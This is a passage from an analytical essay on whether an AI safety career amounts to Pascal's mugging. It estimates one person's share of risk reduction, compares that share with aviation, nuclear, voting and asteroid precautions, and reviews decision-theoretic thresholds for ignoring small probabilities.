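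If the baseline risk is 10% instead of 0.1%, each donor's chance of making the difference is a hundred times larger. It becomes 1 in 1,000 for the billionaire and 1 in 100 million for the smaller donor. Both face the same baseline risk and fund the same work, but only the smaller donor has much reason to worry about Pascal's mugging.

### One person's share

For someone considering a career in AI safety, the simplest estimate divides the whole field's effect by the number of people who produce it:

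10% baseline risk × 10% of it removed ÷ 10,000 careers = 1 in 1,000,000

If the field lowers the risk from 10% to 9%, and each career accounts for a ten-thousandth of that reduction, then one career lowers the risk by one in a million. If the field instead cuts a starting risk of 1% by the same proportion, each career lowers it by one in 10 million. At the summit attendees' median of 25%, the figure is one in 400,000.

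The number of people is the easiest of the three inputs to check. Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 full-time-equivalent people worked on AI safety in September 2025, about 600 in technical research and 500 in other work such as policy and advocacy. McAleese's estimate for 2022 was 400 in total.

McAleese listed organisations and estimated the relevant staff at each, so the count leaves out people who do safety research without using the label or belonging to a listed organisation. A commenter who works on technical safety at a university thought this omission was large. The count also includes some people it shouldn't. The list credits one research centre with 25 people, but an employee there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, published by 80,000 Hours, the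 careers organisation Benjamin Todd co-founded, suggests that 1,100 may be too low and that the true number is a few thousand. For comparison, it notes that a single environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, employs 3,000 to 4,000 people.

The right number to divide by is larger than today's workforce, because people who join later will also contribute. A commenter under Lewis's essay suggested dividing a person's future hours of work by everyone's future hours. Suppose that 3,000 people work on AI safety now and that the field grows by 21% a year, the rate McAleese found for technical researchers. Over ten years, the field's workers would work about 82,000 years in total. Someone who worked throughout would contribute ten of those years, or about one part in 8,200, close to the one in 10,000 above.

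The table shows how the average share changes with each input, and then combines pessimistic and optimistic values:

| Baseline risk | Fraction the field removes | Careers | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1% | 10% | 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 25% | 10% | 10,000 | 1 in 400,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 10% | 50% | 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
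| 10% | 10% | 3,000 | 1 in 300,000 |
| 10% | 10% | 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1% | 1% | 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 25% | 50% | 3,000 | 1 in 24,000 |

Raising the baseline risk from 1% to 25% multiplies the answer by 25, and raising the fraction from 1% to 50% multiplies it by 50. There is less evidence about the fraction, which usually comes from one person's guess, while thousands of people have estimated the baseline risk. Kosonen used a fraction of 1% for the effect of $1 billion, and Wiblin's example used 30%.

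The closest survey evidence comes from Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey, in which safety researchers gave a median probability of 20% that the future will be drastically worse because not enough technical research was done. They evidently thought that enough research could prevent much of the danger. But the question didn't define "enough", and the answers don't show how much the few thousand people now working on safety will achieve.

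The baseline is still the main uncertainty for anyone who takes the lowest estimates seriously. David Thorstad's estimate was one in five million. Even if a field of 10,000 people removed that risk entirely, each person's average share of the reduction would be one in 50 billion.

The inputs also affect each other, because survey estimates already allow for expected safety work. If 10% is the risk that remains after the field removes a tenth of the original, the original risk was 11.1%. The field's work then reduces the risk by 1.1 percentage points, close to the 1 point we would get by treating 10% as the original risk. If the field removes half, the original risk was 20%, and the reduction is 10 points instead of 5.

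A very high baseline risk can reduce the difference that anyone makes, because the same facts that make catastrophe likely may make it hard to prevent. One way to model this is to suppose that the field's work cuts the odds of catastrophe by a tenth, where the odds are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A risk of 10% then falls by 0.9 percentage points, a risk of 50% by 2.6 points, and a risk of 99% by only 0.1 points. On this model, someone who puts the risk at 99% has less reason to expect their work to matter than someone who puts it at 10%.

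Another commenter under Lewis's essay said that the anxiety about mugging really came from having to combine guesses like these. To estimate the chance that a year of their own research would prevent a catastrophe, the commenter might multiply five numbers, each uncertain by a factor of ten. If all five were wrong in the same direction, the result could vary by a factor of 100,000. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, leaving a range of about 170-fold. Even that smaller range, centred on one in a million, runs from about 1 in 77,000 to 1 in 13 million.

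### Why the next person's share may differ from the average

An average share describes what a typical member of the field contributes. Someone deciding whether to join needs to know how much difference joining would make, which can be much smaller than the average share.

People usually take up the most valuable projects first, so later arrivals add less. Suppose each doubling of the field removes the same amount of risk. Growing from one person to 10,000 takes just over 13 doublings, so the last doubling, from 5,000 people to 10,000, accounts for about a thirteenth of the one-point fall. Each of those 5,000 newcomers lowers the risk by about one in 6.6 million, although the average for the whole field is still one in a million.

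An employer who turns down one applicant generally hires another. If the second-best applicant would have done the job 90% as well, the person hired adds only a tenth of what the job achieves. If the job lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, hiring that person lowers it by only one in 10 million. The person's impact shrinks less if the displaced applicant takes another AI safety job, because the field still gains a worker, and shrinks most if the displaced applicant leaves the field.

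The commenter who proposed dividing the work by hours made both points, and called the average share a rough upper bound on an individual's chance of making a difference. They expected that chance to be below one in 1,000 for almost any such problem, and often below one in a million. They thought the average AI safety worker's chance might well be higher than one in a million because so few people had worked on the problem, but warned that growth in the field could change that. They wrote this in 2022, when McAleese counted 400 people working on AI safety.

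The upper bound doesn't hold for everyone, because people's contributions differ. If a tenth of the field produces nine tenths of its results, someone in that tenth has nine times the average share, or about one in 110,000. Someone in the rest of the field has a ninth of the average share, or one in 9 million. Few people can know in advance which group they will be in.

Some results also depend on a threshold. A bill needs a majority, and a company may adopt a safety method only after enough researchers have shown that it works. Only the person whose contribution brings the effort up to the threshold changes the result. People rarely know where the threshold is, so they have to average over the possibilities. Suppose reaching it would lower the risk by one percentage point, and it is equally likely to be anywhere between 5,000 and 15,000 workers. Each new worker in that range then has a 1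 in 10,000 chance of being the one who reaches it. Multiplying that chance by the one-point reduction again gives one in a million.

Thresholds can therefore make an individual's actual contribution all or nothing while leaving the expected contribution unchanged. They can also raise the expected contribution well above the average for someone who has good reason to think the decision is close.

### When many small contributions add up

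Most large projects are made up of contributions that are each negligible. A reader of Thornley's essay thought this gave a separate answer to the charge of mugging, and changed the story in the alley to show why. In the new version, you can take a huge number of costly actions, such as letting the stranger collect other people's wallets. Each action has only a tiny chance of making the difference, but together they are certain to get everyone into heaven, so dismissing each one as a mugging would save the wallets but send everyone to hell.

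Kosonen gives the example of an asteroid about to hit the Earth. Humanity has many defences, each of which costs little and will probably fail. Suppose there are a million interceptors, each with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying the asteroid. Launching all of them gives a 99.995% chance that at least one succeeds. If people refuse to launch any of them because each one's chance is too small, they will almost certainly die.

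AI safety has the same structure if the assumptions above are right. If 10,000 careers each lower the risk by an average of one in a million, together they lower it by one percentage point. If all 10,000 people refused because their own shares were too small, that whole reduction would be lost. A government or foundation that decides whether the field exists should weigh the total reduction in risk against its cost, because the size of each person's share is irrelevant to that decision.

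The argument depends on the contributions adding up, and in Thornley's original story they don't. If the stranger is lying, handing over a million wallets achieves no more than handing over one. Interceptors are different because one may hit after another has missed. AI safety probably resembles both cases. Two teams that test different models can both find dangerous faults, but if a whole line of research rests on a false assumption, everyone working on it will fail. The collective argument doesn't establish how likely that is, so it can't justify the one percentage point it starts from.

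The argument's implications are also less clear for one person who can't decide for the others. Suppose you control a single interceptor and know that people have already launched the other 999,999. Yours matters only if they all miss and it hits, which has a probability of about 1 in 2.2 billion. If nobody else were going to launch, the probability that yours matters would be 1 in 100,000. The average across all million interceptors is about one in a million, which is the wrong figure for your decision in either case.

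Kosonen thinks people plausibly ought to consider other people's decisions and ask whether the group has a reasonable chance of success. A commenter under the summary objected that this is hard to justify for someone who judges acts by their consequences, because that person compares the outcomes of the options they actually have, and "everyone works on AI safety" isn't one of them.

The commenter considered two ways around the objection. The first, rule utilitarianism, tells people to follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone followed them. Refusing every small contribution would be a bad rule by that standard, but the commenter was unconvinced because they could not choose which rules other people follow. The second, evidential decision theory, tells people to choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. If thousands of similar people are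 weighing the same career, your decision to take it is evidence that many of them will too. The commenter found this theory plausible but doubted that these correlations would make enough difference, unless they extended to a vast number of similar people elsewhere in an infinite universe.

A commenter on Lewis's essay raised a related worry, that combining people into a community to make the probability respectable felt a bit arbitrary. The same worker belongs to a team of five, a field of thousands and a species of eight billion, and each has a different probability of success. The worry is easier to answer when someone is choosing for the whole group, such as a foundation deciding whether to fund 50 researchers. The foundation can use the probability that the 50 succeed together, which a researcher deciding whether to become the fifty-first can't do.

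The collective argument changes nothing for someone who maximises expected value, because they already value a one in a million chance of a benefit at a millionth of that benefit. It matters to people who treat small chances as worthless, because they have to explain why they would keep to that policy when a group loses something large if each member follows it. But they could accept that a government should pay 10,000 people to do safety work and still decline to do it themselves, unpaid, in the evenings.

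### Work that may raise the risk

Paying the stranger in the God's coin case either helps or does nothing, which gives it one advantage over AI safety work. A commenter on Thornley's essay pointed out that safety work might also cause a catastrophe that would not otherwise happen. The commenter thought most people in the field believe some respected projects are increasing the danger, though they disagree about which ones. Thornley agreed that anyone going into AI safety should count the probability of causing doom as well as the probability of averting it.

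The relevant quantity is the net change in risk. A project with a three in a million chance of averting a catastrophe and a one in a million chance of causing one lowers the risk by two in a million. If those chances were reversed, the project would raise the risk by the same amount, however high p(doom) is.

Well-meant work can do harm in several ways. Methods that make AI systems follow instructions more reliably also make them more useful, which can attract investment and speed up development. Warnings about how powerful AI could become may encourage people who want that power. A commenter on Lewis's essay added that early choices can heavily influence a young field, so mistaken work might do more damage than waiting until people understood the problem better.

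The same commenter proposed a test for recognising a mugging, which is that reasoning for an action should be ignored if it supports an opposite action equally well. The argument of Pascal's mugger fails this test because some unseen rival might just as easily reward Pascal for keeping his wallet. The commenter also imagined a case in which human-level AI has only a one in a trillion chance of arriving within 200 years, and nobody can tell whether research done now would make it safer or more dangerous. The commenter would dismiss the research in that case because nobody could usefully act on the danger, not because of the danger's low probability.

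Doubt about whether a career will lower or raise the risk can greatly reduce its expected benefit without eliminating it. Suppose a career will change the risk by one in a million, with a 60% chance of lowering it and a 40% chance of raising it. The expected reduction is 60% minus 40%, or 20%, of one in a million, which is one in 5 million. If the chance of lowering the risk were 50%, the expected reduction would be zero. If it were 40%, the career would be expected to raise the risk, and the person should do something else.

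Being unsure about some projects is no reason to give all of them even odds of doing harm, since people don't have to choose projects at random. They can avoid work that mainly makes AI more capable, ask critics to look for harmful side effects, and stop a project when evidence suggests it is harmful. A researcher who checks whether a finished model deceives its users is probably less likely to speed up AI than one who makes the next model better at following instructions.

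This reply is reasonable, but it assumes people can tell which work helps. They can see whether a test finds faults in a model, but not whether finding those faults prevented a catastrophe twenty years later, or whether fixing them gave a company the confidence to build something worse. People in the field disagree about which projects are harmful, which suggests that good intentions and expertise aren't enough to identify the work that helps.

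Adding more people doesn't settle whether the work helps or harms, either. If each of 10,000 careers lowers the risk by a net one in 5 million, together they lower it by 0.2 percentage points. If each is equally likely to raise or lower the risk by the same amount, their expected effect is zero, however many people join. And if they all rely on the same mistaken strategy, together they could raise the risk. Governments face the same uncertainty on a larger scale. A policy that might lower the risk by one in 50 might also raise it by one in 50, so officials have far more reason to worry about whether it will help or harm than about whether their influence is too small to matter.

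## Risks of one in a million that people already act on

The simplest estimate was that one AI safety career has a one in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Gregory Lewis argued that nobody should dismiss a probability of one in a million or more as Pascalian, because people routinely spend time and money on risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 and think of this as ordinary prudence. His examples are good evidence that a risk of that size can deserve attention, but weaker evidence about one person's chance of making a difference, because a pilot or a building inspector takes the same precaution thousands of times.

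Lewis was answering people who put some existential risk at only 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 and concluded that working on it would mean falling for Pascal's wager. He replied that a much smaller risk makes the work much less promising, other things equal, but doesn't rule it out. He thought 1 in 10 billion could reasonably count as Pascalian and 1 in 100 definitely could not. He left open whether different rules apply to probabilities around 10⁻⁶⁰.

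### Aircraft, buildings and reactors

Lewis put the rate of jet engine failure at about one per 400,000 flight hours, and the trade magazine Twin & Turbine attributes a figure of one per 375,000 to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). If Lewis's rate applies to each engine, the chance of an engine failure on a twin-engine jet is 1 in 100,000 for a two-hour flight and 1 in 20,000 for a ten-hour flight. Both chances fall within his range for a typical flight, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000.

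Minor engine trouble is more common. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found an engine-related incident about every 20,000 flight hours, but 98% of them carried little or no risk of an accident. The FAA accepts up to one in-flight shutdown per 20,000 engine-hours when it approves an aircraft type for routes up to two hours from an airport.

Airline pilots nonetheless train for engine failure more than for any other emergency. A retired airline pilot, writing for the American pilots' association AOPA, recalled 53,322 engine-hours without a failure. At Lewis's rate, a pilot has only about a one in eight chance of an engine failure in that many engine-hours.

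A failed engine rarely brings down an airliner, because the aircraft can fly on the other one. Lewis used one in a million flights as a comfortable upper bound on the rate of fatal crashes that start this way. The chance that one pilot's diligence prevents such a crash is even smaller. If an engine fails on 1 flight in 100,000, and skipping the pre-flight briefing would turn 1 in 1,000 of those failures into a crash, then each briefing has a 1 in 100 million chance of saving the aircraft.

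The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Aircraft designers must keep the probability of each such condition on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. They must also assume that any single part will fail, however unlikely that is, and make sure the aircraft survives.

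Aircraft engineers who work on such small risks have far better than a one in a billion chance of making a difference, because the risks recur with every hour flown. Suppose that all the aircraft of one type fly 100 million hours between them. A fault with a probability of one in 100 million per hour would cause one crash on average. An engineer who cuts that probability to one in a billion prevents 0.9 crashes on average.

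Lewis guessed that buildings collapse about once per million structure-years, or less often. An inspector who looks after 1,000 buildings for 30 years covers 30,000 structure-years, so at that rate there is a 3% chance of a collapse. If the inspector's care removes a tenth of the risk that would otherwise exist, the inspector has roughly a 1 in 300 chance of preventing a collapse over the whole career.

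Nuclear regulators worry about larger probabilities. In *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2000), the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recommended keeping an objective of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for severe damage to a reactor's core. An NRC paper from 1997 gives 1 in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactive material. In 1986, the Commission had proposed a guideline that would keep the probability of any large release below one in a million per reactor-year. It stopped trying to define a large release in 1993 because the guideline would have been stricter than its public health goals.

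An inspector at one nuclear plant controls only part of the risk of core damage. If good inspections cut a 1 in 10,000 annual risk by 1%, they have a one in a million chance of preventing an accident each year, or about 1 in 33,000 over 30 years.

### The decisive vote

A single vote changes an election only if it makes or breaks a tie. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), in *Voting as a Rational Choice*, write the probability of this as:

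p = K ÷ n

Here n is the number of voters, and K measures how close people expect the election to be. Suppose forecasters expect each candidate to get between 47% and 53% of the vote, with every result in that range equally likely. The margin could then be up to 6% of the votes either way, a range of 0.12n votes. The chance of an exact tie is about 1/(0.12n), or about 8/n, so K is about 8. With a million voters, the chance is about 1 in 120,000.

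That is far too low to justify voting for personal gain. If the right result were worth $10,000 to the voter, the expected gain would be about eight cents. But an election affects everyone, and the total benefit grows with the population. Edlin and colleagues imagine that a third of the population votes and that the better candidate is worth $10 to each citizen. If N is the population, the expected benefit of one vote is:

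$10 × N ÷ (0.12 × N/3) = $250

The population cancels out, so the answer is the same for a town and a country. A voter who values other people's gains a tenth as much as their own would still find voting worthwhile if the time and trouble cost them less than $25. Barnett (2020) reaches a similar conclusion in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*. For someone who cares equally about every citizen, voting is worthwhile if the chance of a decisive vote is at least one divided by the number of citizens, and the average citizen gains more than twice what voting costs.

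Barnett was arguing against the philosopher Jason Brennan, who thought most votes have an expected benefit far below a millionth of a penny. Brennan relied on a model that put the chance of a decisive vote in a US presidential election at around 1 in 10²⁶⁵⁹. In *Casting the Decisive Vote*, Toby Ord explains that the model goes wrong by treating each voter as an independent coin flip with a known chance, say 50.5%, of favoring one candidate. With more than 100 million voters, the result is then almost certain to be extremely close to 50.5%, so a tie becomes practically impossible. Real forecasters don't know the candidates' support that precisely. In 1985, control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria came down to a single vote among 2,461,708 voters.

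Ord derives a lower bound that needs only the underdog's chance of winning. He assumes that the probability distribution of a candidate's vote share has a single peak. On the side of 50% without the peak, the probabilities can only rise towards 50%, so a tie is at least as likely as the average result on that side. That side contains about n/2 possible results, and its total probability is no lower than the underdog's chance of winning. The chance of a decisive vote is therefore at least twice the underdog's chance divided by n. If the underdog has a 10% chance, the bound is 1 in 5n.

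The bound gives people in one-sided places little reason to vote. Gelman (2024), in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, notes that a tie in California, with 15 to 20 million voters, is much less likely than 1 in 20 million. He also disagrees with the psychologist Paul Meehl, who thought that any probability below 1 in 10,000 was too small to matter in deciding whether to vote. Gelman says that when the probability is multiplied by a large benefit, the difference between one in a million and one in a billion can decide whether voting is worthwhile.

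In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated that the average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election, rising to about 1 in 10 million in the four states where a vote mattered most. If the better result were worth $10 to each of 300 million people, a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding it would be worth $300. Both probabilities are below one in a million, so either Americans who vote to change the result for the public good are falling for Pascal's mugging, or the threshold is too high. Lewis took the second view, which is one reason he called his threshold conservative.

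### Asteroid defence

Lewis estimates that a "planet killer" asteroid has between a 1 in 1 million and a 1 in 10 million chance of hitting the Earth in a given century. Astronomers have searched for the largest asteroids and found none on a collision course, so the risk is lower than an estimate based only on past impacts would be. He thinks most people are still glad that somebody is working on it.

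Even if the whole asteroid search could remove a one in a million risk, and 1,000 careers shared the credit equally, each astronomer's career would have a one in a billion chance of saving the world. This is the closest of Lewis's cases to AI safety, because the disaster would happen only once. But it is weak evidence about what people consider prudent, because the same telescopes also look for smaller asteroids, which hit more often and could destroy a city, and someone might support the search for that reason alone.

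### Precautions that add up over a lifetime

Lewis estimated that crossing a British road without looking both ways adds about an 8 in a million risk of injury. Someone who did this once a day for 80 years would have about a one in five chance of being injured as a result. That cumulative risk is a good reason to look, even for someone who doesn't care about individual risks of 8 in a million.

A commenter on his essay turned this into an objection. The commenter put the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash at about 1%. If wearing a seatbelt on 50,000 trips removes a tenth of that risk, each use has a 1 in 50 million chance of saving the wearer's life, but the habit has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Someone could ignore all probabilities that add up to less than 1 in 1,000 over a lifetime and still wear a seatbelt while dismissing work on extinction. Human extinction can happen only once, so people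 working on it don't have a series of separate disasters to prevent.

The table applies this to the other cases. It uses the made-up assumptions above for pilots, inspectors and astronomers, and 15 presidential elections for voters. Each figure is the chance of making the difference.

| Precaution | Once | Over a lifetime or career |
|---|---|---|
| Looking before crossing a road | 1 in 130,000 | 1 in 5 |
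| Inspecting buildings | 1 in 9 million per building each year | 1 in 300 |
| Wearing a seatbelt | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| A pilot's briefing, over 10,000 flights | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Inspecting a reactor | 1 in 1 million per year | 1 in 33,000 |
| Voting for president in the closest states | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 670,000 |
| Voting for president, average voter | 1 in 60 million | 1 in 4 million |
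| Working on AI safety | – | 1 in 1 million |
| Tracking asteroids | – | 1 in 1 billion |

The one-in-a-million figure for AI safety already covers a whole career, so it is fairest to compare it with the right-hand column. Most of the engineering and road-safety examples there are far above one in a million, and only voting and asteroid defence show people acting on chances that small. The commenter accepted that voting in national elections probably doesn't meet a lifetime threshold of one in a million, at least if changing the result is the only reason to vote.

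The behaviour of pilots and inspectors is also weaker evidence than it looks because they are paid. The same commenter pointed out that a salary can get people to work on a risk even if they don't care about their own small chance of affecting it. The airline and the regulator, which decide how much to spend on safety, have a much larger chance of preventing a crash across a whole fleet.

### Counted frequencies and guesses

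Engineers have records of millions of engine-hours, but there is no comparable record of civilisations building superintelligence. Another commenter on Lewis's essay wrote that airlines learned to prevent crashes partly by having them, and that humanity can't learn to prevent its own destruction this way. The philosopher Richard Chappell thought the evidence behind a probability was the real difference between prudence and a mugging. In his view, even a one in a trillion chance of averting extinction should be taken at face value if good astronomical data supported it, but a number that someone more or less made up could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

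Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998), in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, show how to use forecasting models and data to estimate the chance of a decisive vote, even where no vote has ever been decisive. This is possible because elections produce plenty of related evidence. Edlin and colleagues mention more than 500 congressional elections in a century with margins under 1,000 votes. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable record of near misses involving systems more capable than humans.

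Lewis agreed that the quality of the evidence matters but wanted the probability estimate to reflect it. Someone who finds the arguments about AI outlandish might cut an estimate by several orders of magnitude, and should then act on whatever probability is left. This seems right for the baseline risk, because an estimate of one in ten would have to be 100,000 times too high before the true figure fell to one in a million. One person's share is already about one in a million, so it doesn't have that room for error.

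### How finely to slice a risk

Lewis conceded that any precaution can look negligible if it is divided into small enough pieces. The chance that any one glance before crossing the road will matter falls below some threshold, but hardly anyone would stop looking. He therefore suggested rewording his threshold so that Pascalian worries don't apply if the probability is at least one in a million on "at least one reasonable way to slice it".

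The aviation target came from dividing a larger risk among many possible failures. According to the FAA, British regulators certifying Concorde in the 1960s started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours. They attributed a tenth of these accidents to the aircraft's systems, which gave one per 10 million hours. Checking that all system hazards combined stayed below that total was impractical, so they assumed there were at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. If they had assumed 1,000 conditions, the limit for each would have been one in 10 billion, for the same overall safety.

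The rewording lets wearing a seatbelt pass the threshold, but it also makes the threshold very easy to pass. An asteroid risk of 1 in 10 million per century is too small, but over a thousand years it reaches one in a million. An AI safety career with a 1 in 10 million chance of success passes if it counts as part of a field that lowers the risk by one percentage point. The result then depends on how much time or work it is reasonable to count together, and counting the whole field is more natural for a foundation than for a person choosing a career.

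### A century of risk beside the official targets

The official targets cover a year or an hour, so they need converting before anyone can compare them with an estimate of AI risk this century:

| Risk | Official target | At that rate for 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage at one reactor | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in 100 |
| Large early release from one reactor | 1 in 100,000 per year | 1 in 1,000 |
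| Any large release from one reactor (proposed in 1986) | 1 in 1 million per year | 1 in 10,000 |
| One catastrophic failure condition on one airliner | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour | 1 in 1,100, if it never landed |

A 1/10 chance of an AI catastrophe this century is about ten times the target for core damage at one reactor over a century, and a 1/100 chance is equal to it. A 1/10,000 chance matches the guideline the NRC considered for large releases from one reactor. If 100 reactors each just met the core damage target, the chance of at least one core damage accident in a century would be about 63%.

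Engineers may stop reducing a risk once it meets the target. The NRC described its goals as defining "how safe is safe enough", so the targets are direct evidence only that larger risks deserve work. But regulators demand lower probabilities for worse outcomes. The FAA allows a failure that slightly increases the crew's workload up to about once in 1,000 flight hours, a million times as often as one that destroys the aircraft. Extinction would be far worse than a plane crash or a reactor accident, so by the standards that governments already use, even a baseline of 1/10,000 is too large to ignore if they have some way to reduce it.

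### The price of a career

A vote takes perhaps an hour, while a career takes about 80,000. If each hour of work had a 1 in 10 million chance of changing who becomes president, a career would have a 0.8% chance, which is 8,000 times the one in a million assumed for AI safety. To be as good a use of time as voting in a close state, an AI safety career would have to prevent something 8,000 times as bad as electing the wrong president. If electing the better president is worth $3 billion, as in the $10 example, preventing that harm would have to be worth $24 trillion, or $3,000 for each of the eight billion people now alive.

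Most people would value a life at much more than $3,000, so on these numbers the career compares well with the vote. AI safety researchers also give up less than the full value of 80,000 hours, because they usually earn a salary and would have worked somewhere else anyway. They give up whatever good the other job would have done, along with any difference in pay and enjoyment.

The commenter who raised the lifetime objection was still uneasy. Giving much of one's life to a religion with a 1% chance of being true felt Pascalian to them, and part of them wanted a career that would probably make things much better. People who feel this way can vote and wear seatbelts without contradicting themselves, because neither requires putting most of what they could do for others into an effort that will almost certainly make no difference. Lewis would accept their refusal to join such an effort if they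 had found something that does more good in expectation, but not if their only reason was that one in a million is too small to count.

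## Decision rules that ignore very small or poorly grounded probabilities

Gregory Lewis suggested that nobody should treat a probability of one in a million or more as Pascalian. Other writers have proposed thresholds from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 quadrillion, and some philosophers think there should be no threshold. A 10% or 1% risk of catastrophe is above all of these thresholds. The proposals differ on whether to ignore one person's one in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe, partly because some apply the threshold to the chance that the catastrophe happens and others to the chance of making a difference.

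### How expected value leads to fanaticism

Someone who maximises expected value would give up the certainty of saving one life for a one in a billion chance of saving more than a billion. If the chance were one in 10¹⁰⁰, the prize would have to be more than 10¹⁰⁰ lives. In general, a probability p of a prize V is better than a sure good v whenever:

V > v ÷ p

If there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be, a chance p of winning a large enough finite prize is always better than a sure thing, however small p is and however good the sure thing is. Philosophers call this view fanaticism.

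Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, imagines a donor choosing between two charities for a $2,000 donation. One distributes bednets and would certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other studies how to run computers on positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the distant future. Donating to this research has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives to exist. Even if that chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰, the research has the higher expected value. The same is true for a large enough finite number of lives.

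A traditional argument for maximising expected value is that someone who takes the same gamble often enough will almost certainly average close to its expected value. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, describes a gamble that can't be repeated often enough for this to happen. Satan offers to flip a coin. If it lands heads, he will create a thousand googolplex happy planets (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will be in agony for fifty years, and then he will repeat the offer. He can make 20 million offers before the Sun destroys life on Earth, and the chance of even one head in 20 million flips is one in a googolplex. Pascal, who maximises expected value, finds the offer amazing. If he and his descendants keep accepting, humanity will almost certainly spend a billion years in agony.

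One solution is to put an upper limit on value, so that extra lives add less and less as an outcome approaches the limit. Kosonen finds this implausible in ethics because it implies that saving some very large number of people for certain is better than saving any larger number, however large, with a probability of almost one.

### Thresholds from Buffon to Monton

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested counting very small probabilities as zero to solve what is now called the St Petersburg paradox. In the paradox, a casino flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The casino pays $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected payout (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, ⅛ × $8), and there are infinitely many of them. Someone who judges the game by its expected payout should therefore pay any price to play, although the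 game pays $4 or less three times out of four.

The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring probabilities below 1 in 10,000. This was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which reasonable people usually ignore. In the St Petersburg game, the chance that the first head comes on the thirteenth flip is 1 in 8,192, and the chance that it comes on the fourteenth is 1 in 16,384. A player following Buffon's rule would therefore count only the first thirteen possibilities and pay about $13.

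Condorcet, another eighteenth-century thinker, set the threshold for ignoring a probability at 1 in 144,768. This was the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, which he thought nobody would worry about.

The philosopher Bradley Monton ignores probabilities below about 1 in 2 quadrillion, on the grounds that fifty tails in a row won't happen. Monton doesn't expect everyone to agree on a threshold, but considers a threshold of one half irrational. Someone using Monton's threshold would pay about $50 to play the St. Petersburg game.

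Kosonen points out that no threshold excludes all the objectionable gambles and nothing else. Someone who ignores only chances below 1 in 2 quadrillion must still give up any sure good for a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of a large enough prize. That seems no more sensible than taking the same gamble at slightly worse odds. A vague threshold would make the cutoff less awkward but would still allow gambles that look fanatical.

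Monton argues for a threshold partly on the grounds that people live only once. A person doesn't make enough decisions for long shots to average out, so someone who keeps taking them will probably end up with nothing. Wilkinson thinks this may be a good reason for caution about one's own life, but a weaker one in ethics. How well the world goes depends on the decisions of a great many people, and if they all take long shots, some will succeed. This reply works only if the gambles are sufficiently independent, and payments to the same mugger are not.

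Nicholas Smith defends the more modest view that people may ignore "rationally negligible" probabilities but don't have to. Nobody has the time or computing power to assign perfectly precise probabilities, so any decision rule has to allow a small margin of error. Everyone agrees that people may ignore outcomes with zero probability, and the margin of error lets them also ignore outcomes whose probability is slightly above zero.

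Wilkinson replies that a rule to ignore probabilities below one in a million would also need a margin of error. Perhaps people could then ignore probabilities below two in a million, then by the same reasoning those below three in a million, and so on until they could ignore everything.

Smith's own version also allows paying the mugger, though it solves the St Petersburg paradox, which has infinitely many outcomes. He prefers to let the threshold vary between decisions, and in a choice with finitely many outcomes the threshold can be lower than the probability of the least likely one, so that no outcome is ignored.

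### Which probability the threshold applies to

Under the simplest form of small-probability discounting, which Kosonen calls naive discounting, people ignore every outcome whose probability is below the threshold and maximise expected value over the rest. The result depends on how they list the outcomes. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, spread evenly over time. The probability is then 1 in 1,000 for any particular year, well above Buffon's threshold, but about 1 in 365,000 for any particular day, well below it. People who list the outcomes by year would therefore count the whole 10%, but they would ignore all of it if they listed the outcomes by day.

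Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, suggest a fix called tail discounting. People rank all the outcomes from worst to best and ignore those at each extreme, up to a threshold probability. Splitting a catastrophe into separate outcomes by the day it happens no longer matters, because those outcomes stay next to each other in the ranking.

This version also gives one person's contribution almost exactly the same weight as plain expected value does. Suppose the only possible outcomes are catastrophe and survival, with a 10% chance of catastrophe and Buffon's threshold of 0.01%. Dropping the worst 0.01% leaves about a 9.99% chance of catastrophe. A career that lowers the original 10% by one in a million also lowers the remaining 9.99% by one in a million.

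Kosonen adds that extinction could count under tail discounting even if its own probability were below the threshold. If there is a substantial chance of futures worse than extinction, such as ones containing enormous suffering, extinction isn't at the extreme end of the range of outcomes.

Critics who call AI safety a Pascalian bet usually have something else in mind. They want to ignore the small chance that one person makes a difference, even if the catastrophe itself is likely. Kosonen shows that state discounting captures this. Someone considering a career in AI safety might divide the possibilities like this:

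- Catastrophe happens whatever the person does, with a probability of about 10%.
- Catastrophe happens unless the person takes the job, with a probability of one in a million.
- No catastrophe happens whatever the person does, with a probability of about 90%.

With Buffon's threshold, the person ignores the middle possibility. The career then looks useless.

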